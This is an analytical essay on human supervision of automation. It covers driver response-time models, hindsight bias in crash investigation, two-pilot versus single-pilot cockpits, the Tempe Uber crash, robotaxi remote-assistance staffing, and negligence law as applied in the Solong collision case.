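The driver therefore starts to brake 1.15 seconds after perceiving the danger. The values come mostly from Japanese data and partly from American braking experiments. They describe a fast driver, since even the quicker group in Horrey and Wickens' simulator study took 1.5 seconds. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car travels about 12 metres in the extra 0.35 seconds.

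Volvo's test-track experiments are a tougher check on the regulation's hypothetical driver. At 70 km/h, with an obstacle three seconds (about 58 metres) ahead, that driver would have stopped in about 53 metres. But 28% of the real drivers in the later experiments hit the obstacle, many of them because they expected the car to act.

The regulation uses the model to judge an automated system against a person driving manually, and a demanding standard is appropriate for that. But an investigator who used it to judge a person supervising automation would assume away one of the main reasons supervisors fail.

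Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, uses a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), which represents a driver who is sober, never looks away and never gets sleepy. The model has no fixed response time. Engström and colleagues at Waymo argue that drivers respond when events contradict what they expect, so response time should be measured from when the situation begins to look surprising. Evidence builds up faster when a car ahead brakes suddenly than when it slows gradually, so the driver responds sooner.

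Engström and colleagues fitted this model to drivers' responses in crashes and near-crashes recorded by a large American study of everyday driving. These responses are a better basis than a laboratory test in which people press a button when a light comes on. The model also avoids having to choose a single response time for every situation. However, someone has to judge from the recording when the surprise began, and people may disagree.

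Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, then put the model driver into reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, as the road user responding to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions, compared with 75% for Waymo's automated system. Waymo has an interest in its own system's figure, but the model driver's result is more useful here. It shows that a sober driver who never looked away would still have crashed in more than a third of these cases, so investigators cannot infer from a crash alone that the driver was inattentive.

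### Knowing how it ended

Investigators know which of many dim shapes on the road was the stopped car, but the driver did not. Knowing this can expose them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975 by giving people accounts of events and telling only some of them how the events turned out. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more likely and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

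Hindsight bias also affects judgements of fault. In a 1995 experiment, Kamin and Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about three-quarters thought the risk too small to justify the cost. Another group learned that the flood had happened, and a majority found the city negligent for not taking the same precautions.

Hindsight bias can enter an avoidability analysis through the choice of starting point. The Honda was visible for twelve seconds to somebody who knew where to look, but starting the clock at the looming threshold leaves about four seconds. An investigator who has already decided that the driver was careless may not think to try the later starting point.

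Drivers are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. The NTSB acknowledges that drivers on a nearly empty motorway at night do not expect a stopped car, and cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes and had to spot sudden hazards. When half the clips contained a hazard, people needed between a quarter and half a second of video, depending on their age, to identify hazards with 80% accuracy. When only 1% of the clips contained one, they missed 57% of the hazards. A stopped car in a motorway lane is probably much rarer than that.

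This is strong evidence that a glance of 0.2 seconds was useless to the driver in San Antonio, but weaker evidence that a driver who kept watching would have missed the Honda. The participants had only a fraction of a second, while that driver would have had several seconds. Investigators should therefore allow a longer response time when a hazard is rare, but its rarity does not make it undetectable.

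Investigators can limit hindsight bias by fixing the response times and the starting point before they calculate the result, and by publishing a range of results. If a driver could have avoided the crash under every reasonable assumption, hindsight can have little influence on the finding. If a half-second difference in response time changes the answer, as it does for the San Antonio driver when looming is the only cue, investigators should report that the finding depends on the response time they assumed. The 35-second delay partly followed this approach, although testing several delays would have been more informative.

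### Would a peer have done the same?

Critics also object that the analysis compares supervisors with an imaginary person whose attention never lapses. Nobody watches a reliable machine for hours that way, so the comparison will make almost every real supervisor look negligent.

Investigators use an ideal, attentive driver as the benchmark partly to find out whether paying attention would have given the person a chance to intervene. If they used a typical, distracted driver instead, they might find that a crash was unavoidable merely because most people would have been looking at a screen. Deciding whether it is fair to blame the person for not paying attention requires a different comparison.

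The substitution test is meant for that second decision. The aviation psychologist Neil Johnston proposed it in the 1990s, and James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, made it widely known. Investigators consider whether a colleague with similar training and experience, given only the information available at the time, would probably have acted differently. If not, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent the next accident, and investigators should look harder at the design, training or working conditions. They can also put the case to actual peers, preferably without telling them how it ended.

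The simulator sessions after flight 1549 came close to a real substitution test. Besides trying to reach an airport, pilots tried to ditch on the river at the angle Airbus had assumed when it certified the aircraft, about half a degree below horizontal. The captain had descended at 3.4 degrees. In 11 of 12 usable attempts, the pilots descended at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot using a special technique did better. It would have made little sense to blame the captain for missing the target, since nearly all his peers missed it too.

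The test is harder to apply to drivers, who have no common training. Many users of partial automation would probably have glanced at a navigation screen, as the driver in San Antonio did. The NTSB cites a study by Mueller and colleagues in which drivers using a hands-on system received a first warning to hold the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, so ignoring the instructions is not unusual. Fewer people would have kept looking away after two warnings in 21 seconds. In Philadelphia, a peer would have to be a sober driver with similar experience, and many such drivers would not have gone through a work zone at 27 mph over the limit.

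A common habit can also be dangerous. If the substitution test excused whatever most drivers do, the standard would fall as drivers came to trust their cars more. The test is better at showing where a remedy might work. After the NTSB published its findings, KTVZ reported Ford's response that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That can be true of a system that works as designed but relies on drivers to be more attentive than most are.

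The time available also affects how much allowance a peer deserves. A few tenths of a second can decide a case on a motorway, but ships' crews often have many minutes, as they did before the container ship Solong hit an anchored tanker in 2025. When a crew had that long, slow reactions can seldom explain a failure to act, so investigators have to find out why nobody noticed the danger or why those who did notice it waited.

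## Whether a second person makes supervision safer

On a two-pilot flight deck, each pilot's job includes catching the other's mistakes. Pilots' unions argue that only another person can do this well enough. Jason Ambrosi, president of the pilots' union ALPA, argues that a second pilot catches errors, shares the work in an emergency and can fly the aircraft if the first falls ill (International Transport Workers' Federation, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, December 2026).

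Aircraft manufacturers reply that automation could do these jobs during the cruise, the long and usually quiet part of a flight. They have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone while the other sleeps. Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest, and airlines would need fewer of them under this arrangement. Airbus was studying the use of one pilot during the cruise, but not for a whole flight, according to Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023). An industry source said that an A350 flown this way would have extra automatic protection against threats such as fire and engine failure. Airbus was still developing the idea in April 2025, according to DW's *Would you fly with one pilot in the cockpit?* (2025).

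Unions are protecting jobs as well as passengers, and manufacturers want to sell aircraft that cost less to crew. Without evidence on how well two people supervise together, either side's confidence is little reason to believe its position.

### The arithmetic of a second observer

Suppose one person detects 80% of failures. A second person who is equally good and works independently also detects 80% of the failures the first one misses. Together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%, so they detect 96%. Engineers use the same reasoning when they install duplicate pumps or computers.

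But people behave differently when they know someone else is watching too. If sharing the task cuts each person's detection rate to 60%, the pair misses 16% (40% of 40%) and detects 84%, which is still slightly better than one person working alone. The gain disappears if each person's rate falls to about 55%.

Two people may also miss the same failures, because they look at the same misleading display or are both tired at four in the morning. If each person misses a share *m* of failures, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then

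share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m).

The correlation is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both people always miss the same failures.

| Each person detects | Correlation between misses | The pair detects |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 96% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 88% |
| 60% | 0 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.17 | 80% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 72% |

A fairly weak correlation of 0.17 is enough to remove the small gain left after both people reduced their effort. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse than one person who knows nobody else is watching.

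The political scientist Scott Sagan calculated how reliable crews of different sizes would be if each new person made everyone about 15% less reliable. A crew of two or three did better than one person, but larger crews eventually did worse. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite the calculation in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*.

### Pairs in the laboratory

In 2016, Cymek and colleagues tested whether people reduce their effort. They had 36 participants, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Each participant ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed conditions in the reaction chambers. Participants had five seconds to begin checking a diagnosis, and a full check required them to open two sets of raw data.

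Some participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same automation, and that only the team's result counted. A partition separated the desks, and the partners could not talk. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked it rather than how many failures they found.

| | Working alone | Each person who shared the task | Both partners combined |
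|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | 112 | 85 | 125 |
| Share of all diagnoses | 78% | 59% | 87% |

People who shared the task made about 25% fewer checks than people who worked alone. This is social loafing, and the participants do not seem to have been aware of it, since the two groups reported similar motivation. As the session went on, people with partners checked slightly less and people working alone checked slightly more.

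Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing cancelled the benefit of a second person, because the pairs' 125 checks were not statistically significantly more than the lone operators' 112. But in a sample this small, a real gain of 11% could easily fail to reach significance. The experiment is good evidence that people loaf, but weaker evidence that a second person adds no benefit.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) followed this with two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, the teams did no better than single operators. If a lone operator found 80% of failures, a 25% reduction would leave each partner finding 60%, and together they would find 84% if their misses were independent. An advantage of four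 percentage points is hard to detect and could easily disappear if partners miss the same failures.

Another group in the same experiments shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than single operators did. Cymek restored the advantage of a second person through this expectation alone, without changing the task or the automation.

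Pairs can also share a misplaced trust in the machine. In Skitka's work for NASA, students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to mention. In a second experiment, which Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss such events and to follow wrong instructions. Training people about these errors made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no less likely to miss an event. If two students had each missed 41% of events independently, both would have missed only about 17%. Crews did no better than one person, so their members' misses were far from independent. Skitka and colleagues did not record how closely each person monitored, so we cannot tell from their results whether crew members put in less effort or simply made the same mistakes.

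These experiments are a poor model of an airline cockpit in one respect. The partners in Cymek's study did identical work behind a partition, whereas pilots sit side by side, talk, and have different jobs. A pilot assigned to monitor the flight who says nothing while the aircraft drifts off course has visibly failed at that task. The laboratory results apply more directly to control rooms where several people watch the same screens and nobody knows who has checked them.

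### One pilot awake, one asleep

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the most detailed study of the manufacturers' proposal from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, and published the results in June 2025. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines whether one pilot alone in the cruise for up to 150 minutes could be as safe as two on duty. European airlines already use a shorter version of this arrangement, called controlled rest. A pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, then has 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The proposal would make the period alone about three times as long.

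In one part of *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews in an A350 simulator in Munich. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill off the coast of Portugal. The cabin crew called the cockpit four times as the passenger lost consciousness, improved and then had a heart attack. The pilot flying, usually a first officer, was alone at first. He pressed a button to recall the captain, who was waiting elsewhere in the building and returned about two minutes later.

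Four pilots recalled the captain after the first or second call. The other five waited until the final call, when a doctor on board wanted an immediate landing. Pilots who asked for help early tended to have less work, because they could share the decision and the planning. Several of the pilots who waited were very experienced and said their priority was to reach the destination.

One pilot who waited decided alone to divert to Lisbon, overlooking that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The crew discovered the mistake after the captain came back and the two worked through a standard decision-making method together. They diverted to Faro instead, losing only a few minutes' flying time.

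Zon and Roelen cite this as an example of how vulnerable a pilot is when deciding alone, but the returning captain had himself asked air traffic control for directions to Lisbon before the crew found the error. In another crew, the returning captain was the first to choose Lisbon. A second pilot was therefore not enough to catch the mistake immediately, and the structured discussion seems to have mattered as much as the extra person. The experiment also had no flights with both pilots on duty throughout, so it does not show how often an ordinary crew would have made the same choice.

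The experimenters had told returning captains not to take part in decisions for 15 minutes, the time allowed for recovering from sleep. Five of the nine broke this rule, although none of them had slept. In a real emergency, a captain would probably find it even harder to stay out of decisions.

### Tired pilots and slow awakenings

People think less clearly just after waking, a state called sleep inertia. Zon and Roelen found in the scientific literature that it can last up to 35 minutes. In an emergency, a pilot flying alone might therefore have to choose between waiting for help and accepting help from someone who is still groggy. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what has happened and put on an oxygen mask.

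Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, tested this in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig. They planned to test ten crews twice each but recruited only five, who each came once. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. Three crews had their rest period cut short when the destination airport closed, then had an engine fire about four minutes after the resting pilot woke up. Two crews finished the rest period normally and had the same fire later.

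| Average time after the fire warning | Rest cut short (3 crews) | Full rest (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew releases the first fire extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Crew releases the second | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Crew clears the fire warning | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The urgent steps took about the same time in both groups. Most of the difference in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes, and clearing the warning is not urgent. But one of the woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the other pilot had to do both jobs and check his own work.

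There are too few results for any statistical test, and the conditions may have made sleep inertia milder than it can be. The two woken pilots whose sleep the team could record had slept for only 38 minutes on average, and both woke from light sleep.

The pilots who stayed awake may have been a bigger problem. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. They had no coffee or food to help them stay awake, and some avoided moving or calling the cabin so as not to disturb their sleeping colleague. One said that a bored, exhausted pilot could be in worse shape than one who had just woken up. This fits the research on vigilance, and it means that sending one pilot to rest can weaken the other's supervision.

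Fatigue seems to be a more common threat than sudden illness. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024) cite a rate of medical incapacitation of up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*. At that rate, a pilot would become incapacitated in roughly one in 900,000 solo periods of 150 minutes. The team also surveyed about 6,300 European pilots, and fatigue was the kind of incapacitation or impairment they mentioned most often. Pilots who had experienced it may have been more likely to respond, so the survey cannot give a reliable rate.

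A second pilot can detect both problems. In a 1971 simulation, crews took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of 90 seconds, to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no monitoring equipment that performed as well. Sensors can measure eyelids or heart rate, but a colleague can also notice confused speech and ask a question. A system that watches for pilots' control inputs would be slow to detect a problem during cruise, when an alert pilot may have nothing to do for a long time.

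### "Not demonstrated" and what followed

Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. Their main concerns were incapacitation, sleep inertia and the loss of cross-checking. They could not assess several of the systems meant to solve these problems because manufacturers had not supplied the details. The study therefore shows that manufacturers had not made their case, partly because they withheld evidence that might support it, but it does not prove that the proposal is unsafe.

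The savings are uncertain too. Zon and Roelen did not expect airlines to benefit financially unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of plans to do so.

EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*), and after the study it paused the work. The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness, and to prove its benefits on flights with two pilots first (Gilbert, 2025, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*). Starting with two pilots is sensible because the second pilot protects passengers while everyone learns how often the new systems fail. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expected Airbus's advanced automation projects, such as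 Dragonfly, to remain at the research stage for some years.

American regulators have also moved towards requiring two pilots on some business jets. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, reports that in September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, a change that affects about 1,250 aircraft. These jets are much smaller than airliners and many are decades old, so the decision is weak evidence about whether a new cockpit could replace a pilot.

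### Air France 447: three pilots without a shared picture

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The flight had three pilots so that they could take turns resting. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in 2012.

The captain went to rest about eight minutes before the emergency, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The BEA criticised the lack of clear instructions on how they should divide the work. Ice crystals then blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings. The aircraft was still flying normally. The readings returned after about a minute, and the pilots could have waited for them by keeping the aircraft's attitude and engine power steady.

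Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot flying takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| About 25 seconds | The other co-pilot notices the climb and tells him to go back down |
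| About 45 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and the other co-pilot calls the captain |
| About 1.5 minutes | The other co-pilot takes control, but the pilot flying takes it back without saying so, and the captain returns |
| About 3.5 minutes | The pilot flying mentions that he has been holding the nose up, and the captain tells him not to climb |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

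The second co-pilot was a partial check on the pilot flying. He noticed the climb within half a minute and said so, and the pilot flying lowered the nose slightly, but not enough. Neither said aloud that the aircraft had stalled. The two control sticks on this Airbus do not move together, so the second co-pilot could not easily see or feel that his colleague was still pulling back.

When the captain arrived, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute and his two colleagues could not explain why. He had missed the events that caused the stall, and the most useful clue, the stall warning, had become misleading. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the readings behind the warning as invalid and silenced it. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to be causing the problem. All three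 pilots had the same confusing information, so their mistakes were far from independent.

The captain heard less than a minute before impact that his colleague had been holding the nose up. The BEA concluded that the crew never identified the stall and that the pilots' cooperation had gradually broken down. It recommended better criteria and training for the pilot who replaces a resting captain.

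The crash shows that adding a person late in an emergency may not help much. A pilot who had just woken up under the manufacturers' proposal would face the same problem, and crews in the A320 experiment said it had been hard to come together again as a team. The crash is not evidence that one pilot would have done better, since a lone pilot who pulled the nose up would have had nobody to object.

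### Tempe: from two operators to one

In 2017, Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona with two employees in each car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other sat beside them with a laptop and recorded what the system did. That autumn, Uber removed the second person and gave some of the recording work to the one who remained.

About five months later, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, and killed her. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed the last seconds:

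| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg but does not recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The car repeatedly changes its classification and fails to predict her path correctly |
| 1.2 | The car determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow |
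| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the self-driving system was on. The designers relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the system alerted her too late for her to respond.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, while a television programme streamed to the phone. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the programme and was looking at work messages on another device.

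The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

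The second employee, whose job involved looking at a laptop, might not have seen Herzberg in time. But a colleague in the next seat would almost certainly have noticed the operator looking down for a third of the trip. The partners in Cymek's study could not provide this kind of check because a partition kept them from seeing each other.

Uber could have achieved some of the same effect without a second person by regularly reviewing the video its cars recorded of operators. In Cymek's experiments, people monitored more carefully when they expected someone to review their individual performance. Uber's supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, and operators who knew this had little reason to expect a review. After the crash, Uber put two people back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

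### One person, many vehicles

Driverless taxi companies, by contrast, have nobody at the wheel. A small number of people in remote offices help when a car cannot decide what to do. At Waymo, these assistants usually answer a question or suggest a route, and the car continues to drive itself.

A simple formula estimates how many machines one person can handle. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced the idea in 2003 and called it fan-out:

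fan-out = time a machine can work unaided / time each intervention takes + 1.

In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then head of the robotaxi company Cruise, said its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, each car drives unaided for 97 minutes for every three minutes of help, so fan-out is 97 / 3 + 1, or about 33. Cruise said it actually had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

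Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that cars take turns. With 33 cars, the assistant would be busy every minute of the shift, and only if each call arrived just as the last one ended. Real calls overlap. If one assistant looks after 20 cars, and each needs help 3% of the time at random, the chance that at least one of the other 19 already needs help when a car calls is

1 − 0.97¹⁹ ≈ 44%.

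Companies can reduce the waiting without hiring anyone by letting assistants share a larger fleet:

| Arrangement | Chance that a car calls when every assistant is busy |
|---|---|
| 1 assistant for 20 cars | 44% |
| 1 assistant for 10 cars | 24% |
| 10 assistants sharing 200 cars | 8% |

The last arrangement has as many cars per person as the first. These figures are slightly optimistic because they leave out the backlog that builds up while cars wait. They also depend on calls being independent, just as the arithmetic for two observers depends on misses being independent.

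On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. Waymo later said the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and that some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Sharing assistants across a city does not help when every car has the same problem at once.

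In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars, although each assistant covers fewer in practice because some cars are always parked or charging. If all 3,000 were on the road, the assistants could keep up only if each car needed help less than 2.3% of the time. If each car needed help 3% of the time, as at Cruise, the assistants would fall steadily behind.

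The low staffing therefore suggests that Waymo's cars seldom need help, or need it only briefly, but it does not show that anyone is watching them. An assistant with 43 cars can only respond to calls, and a car calls only when it detects a problem. The Uber car in Tempe detected Herzberg more than five seconds before it hit her but sounded an alert only in the last fifth of a second, so a remote assistant waiting for a call would have learned about her after the crash.

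## What a lone operator and a crew owe to others

A remote assistant responsible for 43 cars, an officer alone on a ship's bridge and a co-pilot beside a captain may all face negligence claims after an accident. Courts apply much the same test to all three, but what it requires depends on each person's job and on who else was there to share it.

### How courts judge carelessness

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and caused the harm by doing so. Anyone in charge of a car, ship or aircraft owes a duty to people nearby, so most disputes about supervisors are over whether they met that standard and whether their failure caused the harm.

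The standard of care makes little allowance for inexperience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner on her third driving lesson to the standard of a competent, qualified driver. A supervisor who is new to an automated system can expect similar treatment. The standard is also set by what a reasonable person would do, which may be more than most people do. Evidence that most people look away from a reliable machine will therefore seldom excuse a supervisor who did, though it may help to show that the designer should not have relied on people to keep watching.

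The American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a lone attendant. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank when the man employed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. He concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

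Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. In an invented example, a second lookout would cost a shipowner £30,000 a year, and a ship with one watchkeeper has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a collision costing £100 million. Halving that chance would produce an expected saving of £50,000 a year, so the owner should provide the lookout. Cutting it by a quarter would save only £25,000, so the formula would not require one. The legal answer can therefore depend on how much a second person helps, which psychologists have not settled. Courts rarely have such numbers and usually weigh the same factors by judgement.

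Following common practice is not always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned the crews about. Few tug owners supplied radio receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful device.

Courts usually decide causation by considering whether the harm would have happened without the carelessness. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a doctor failed to examine a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The hospital was not liable for his death because he would have died even with treatment. An avoidability analysis applies the same test to a supervisor. If a driver was reading a phone but could not have stopped in time even if watching the road, the driver was careless but did not cause the collision. The driver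 may still have caused any extra injury that earlier braking would have prevented.

A criminal conviction requires much more than ordinary carelessness. In *R v Adomako* (1994), the leading English case on gross negligence manslaughter, an anaesthetist supervising a ventilator failed to notice for about six minutes that the patient's oxygen tube had come off it, and the patient died. The House of Lords left it to the jury to decide whether such a breach was bad enough to be a crime. The carelessness must also have created a serious and obvious risk of death. In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal added that the risk must be obvious from what the defendant already knew, not from what a proper check would have revealed, which could help a supervisor who never checked.

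### When one person may keep watch

A lone operator has to spot the danger, decide what to do and warn everyone else. At sea, the collision rules require a lookout by sight, hearing and every other available means that suits the conditions. The lookout is meant to allow a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision, so a radar left running with nobody studying it does not satisfy the rule.

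The STCW Code, which sets international standards for seafarers' training and watchkeeping, lets the officer of the watch act as the only lookout in daylight. On each occasion, the officer must have carefully assessed the situation and established "without doubt" that it is safe to do so. The assessment must cover the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers. Someone must also be immediately available to come to the bridge if the situation changes. The permission can lapse during a watch, so an officer who could safely be alone in open water may need to call a lookout before reaching an anchorage.

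SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, requires most sizeable ships to carry a bridge navigational watch alarm as a check on the watchkeeper, and to keep it on while under way. The watchkeeper must reset it every 3 to 12 minutes. Otherwise, a light flashes on the bridge, and 15 seconds later an alarm sounds there. After another 15 seconds, the alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer can hear it, and later it alerts other crew members.

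A ship travelling at 16 knots with the alarm set to its longest interval covers 3.2 nautical miles before the light first flashes. The alarm is good at detecting that an officer has collapsed or fallen asleep. It is much less useful when an officer is awake but distracted, because the officer can press the button without looking out of the window. Ford's gaze timer had the same weakness.

### The Solong

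On 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was anchored off the Humber estuary in England with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. The Solong was travelling at about 16 knots. The collision caused an explosion and fire that killed Mark Pernia, a 38-year-old seaman at the Solong's bow. Riviera reported, citing accident investigators' early findings, that the ship's master, Vladimir Motin, had been the only watchkeeper since 7 a.m.

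A jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to six years' imprisonment (Baker, 2026, *R v Vladimir Motin*). Before passing sentence, the judge had to decide whether Motin had not seen the tanker until the moment of impact, or had seen it in good time and failed to steer away, stop or warn anyone.

Motin himself gave the second explanation. He said he had identified the risk from eight miles away, half an hour before the collision, and had chosen to wait until the tanker was a mile off before turning. He then tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering, pressed the wrong button and thought the steering had failed.

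In a separate ruling on the facts, Baker rejected this account as highly implausible. Anyone watching the tanker carefully from three miles away would have realised that it was anchored, and would probably not have waited so long to turn. Motin had used the same two steering buttons for months, one marked with a robot's head and the other with a ship's wheel. Even without steering, he could have ordered an emergency stop half a mile from the tanker. After the collision he did almost nothing for a minute, which was more likely if the impact had surprised him than if he had been bracing for it. He also described the accident to his chief engineer as if he had noticed the tanker only at the last moment.

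Baker concluded that Motin had probably kept no proper lookout from about 10:00 ship's time until the collision at 10:46:57. The Solong would have covered more than 12 nautical miles in that time. Its radar first picked up the tanker about 37 minutes before impact. For 20 to 30 minutes of this period, the chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with Motin, but neither was there as a lookout.

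Motin's own story was worse for him than the prosecution's main case. A master who knew that a collision was coming and sailed on at full speed without sounding an alarm would have shown a reckless disregard for life. Baker thought a gross failure to look was somewhat less culpable. He also thought it wrong to give Motin a longer sentence based on a story that was probably false.

The choice affected the sentence because English guidelines give a range of three to seven years for medium culpability and a starting point of eight years for high. Baker placed the offence at the top of the medium range and took off a year, mainly for Motin's previous good record and some remorse.

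The ranking makes sense if punishment depends on what a person chose to do, but it is a poor guide to prevention. A watchkeeper who sees a hazard and makes a bad decision can still change that decision, while one who has not looked has no later chance to act. Despite what *Rose* might suggest, failing to see the tanker did not protect Motin. He knew the coast from earlier voyages and should have been thinking about the anchorage ahead, so the risk of sailing towards it without a lookout was obvious from what he already knew.

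Motin had knowingly broken SOLAS by routinely sailing without a watch alarm in use, so Baker gave him less credit for his record. But Baker made no finding that the alarm would have prevented the collision, calling that suggestion speculative. Motin was awake and had company for part of the time, so he might have kept resetting it.

Baker found that sounding the general alarm, which calls the crew to assemble, would "surely have saved" Pernia. But the master, the only person on watch, failed to look and did not see the tanker, so had no reason to sound the alarm that would have got Pernia off the bow.

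Both vessels had more crew than their minimum safe level, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*, but neither had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. An officer has to consider conditions such as patchy visibility before standing watch alone. Baker did not decide whether Motin should have had a second person with him, or whether the shipowner should have noticed that the watch alarm was not in use.

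Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) is better placed to examine those questions. It announced its early findings in *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025). The full investigation was to cover watchkeeping, crewing, fatigue and the use of the anchorage (MAIB, 2025). No final report seems to have appeared by early December 2026. When one does, it will not determine who was liable. MAIB investigates to prevent future accidents, according to the standing notice in its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), which concerns two other vessels. Courts normally cannot use its reports to decide liability, so witnesses have one less reason to hold back.

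### One commander, several duties

In a crew, people share the work of supervision, but one person keeps command. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on how to operate it. Under international rules, that pilot has this responsibility whether or not they are handling the controls. A captain can therefore let a first officer fly and remain in command.

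The captain's final authority does not relieve the other crew members of their own duties, and it does not excuse a co-pilot who sees a dangerous error and keeps quiet. European rules require every member of an airline crew to tell the commander about any fault or incident that could endanger the flight, unless someone else has already done so. Under an airline's procedures, the pilot monitoring may also have to take control if the other pilot stops responding.

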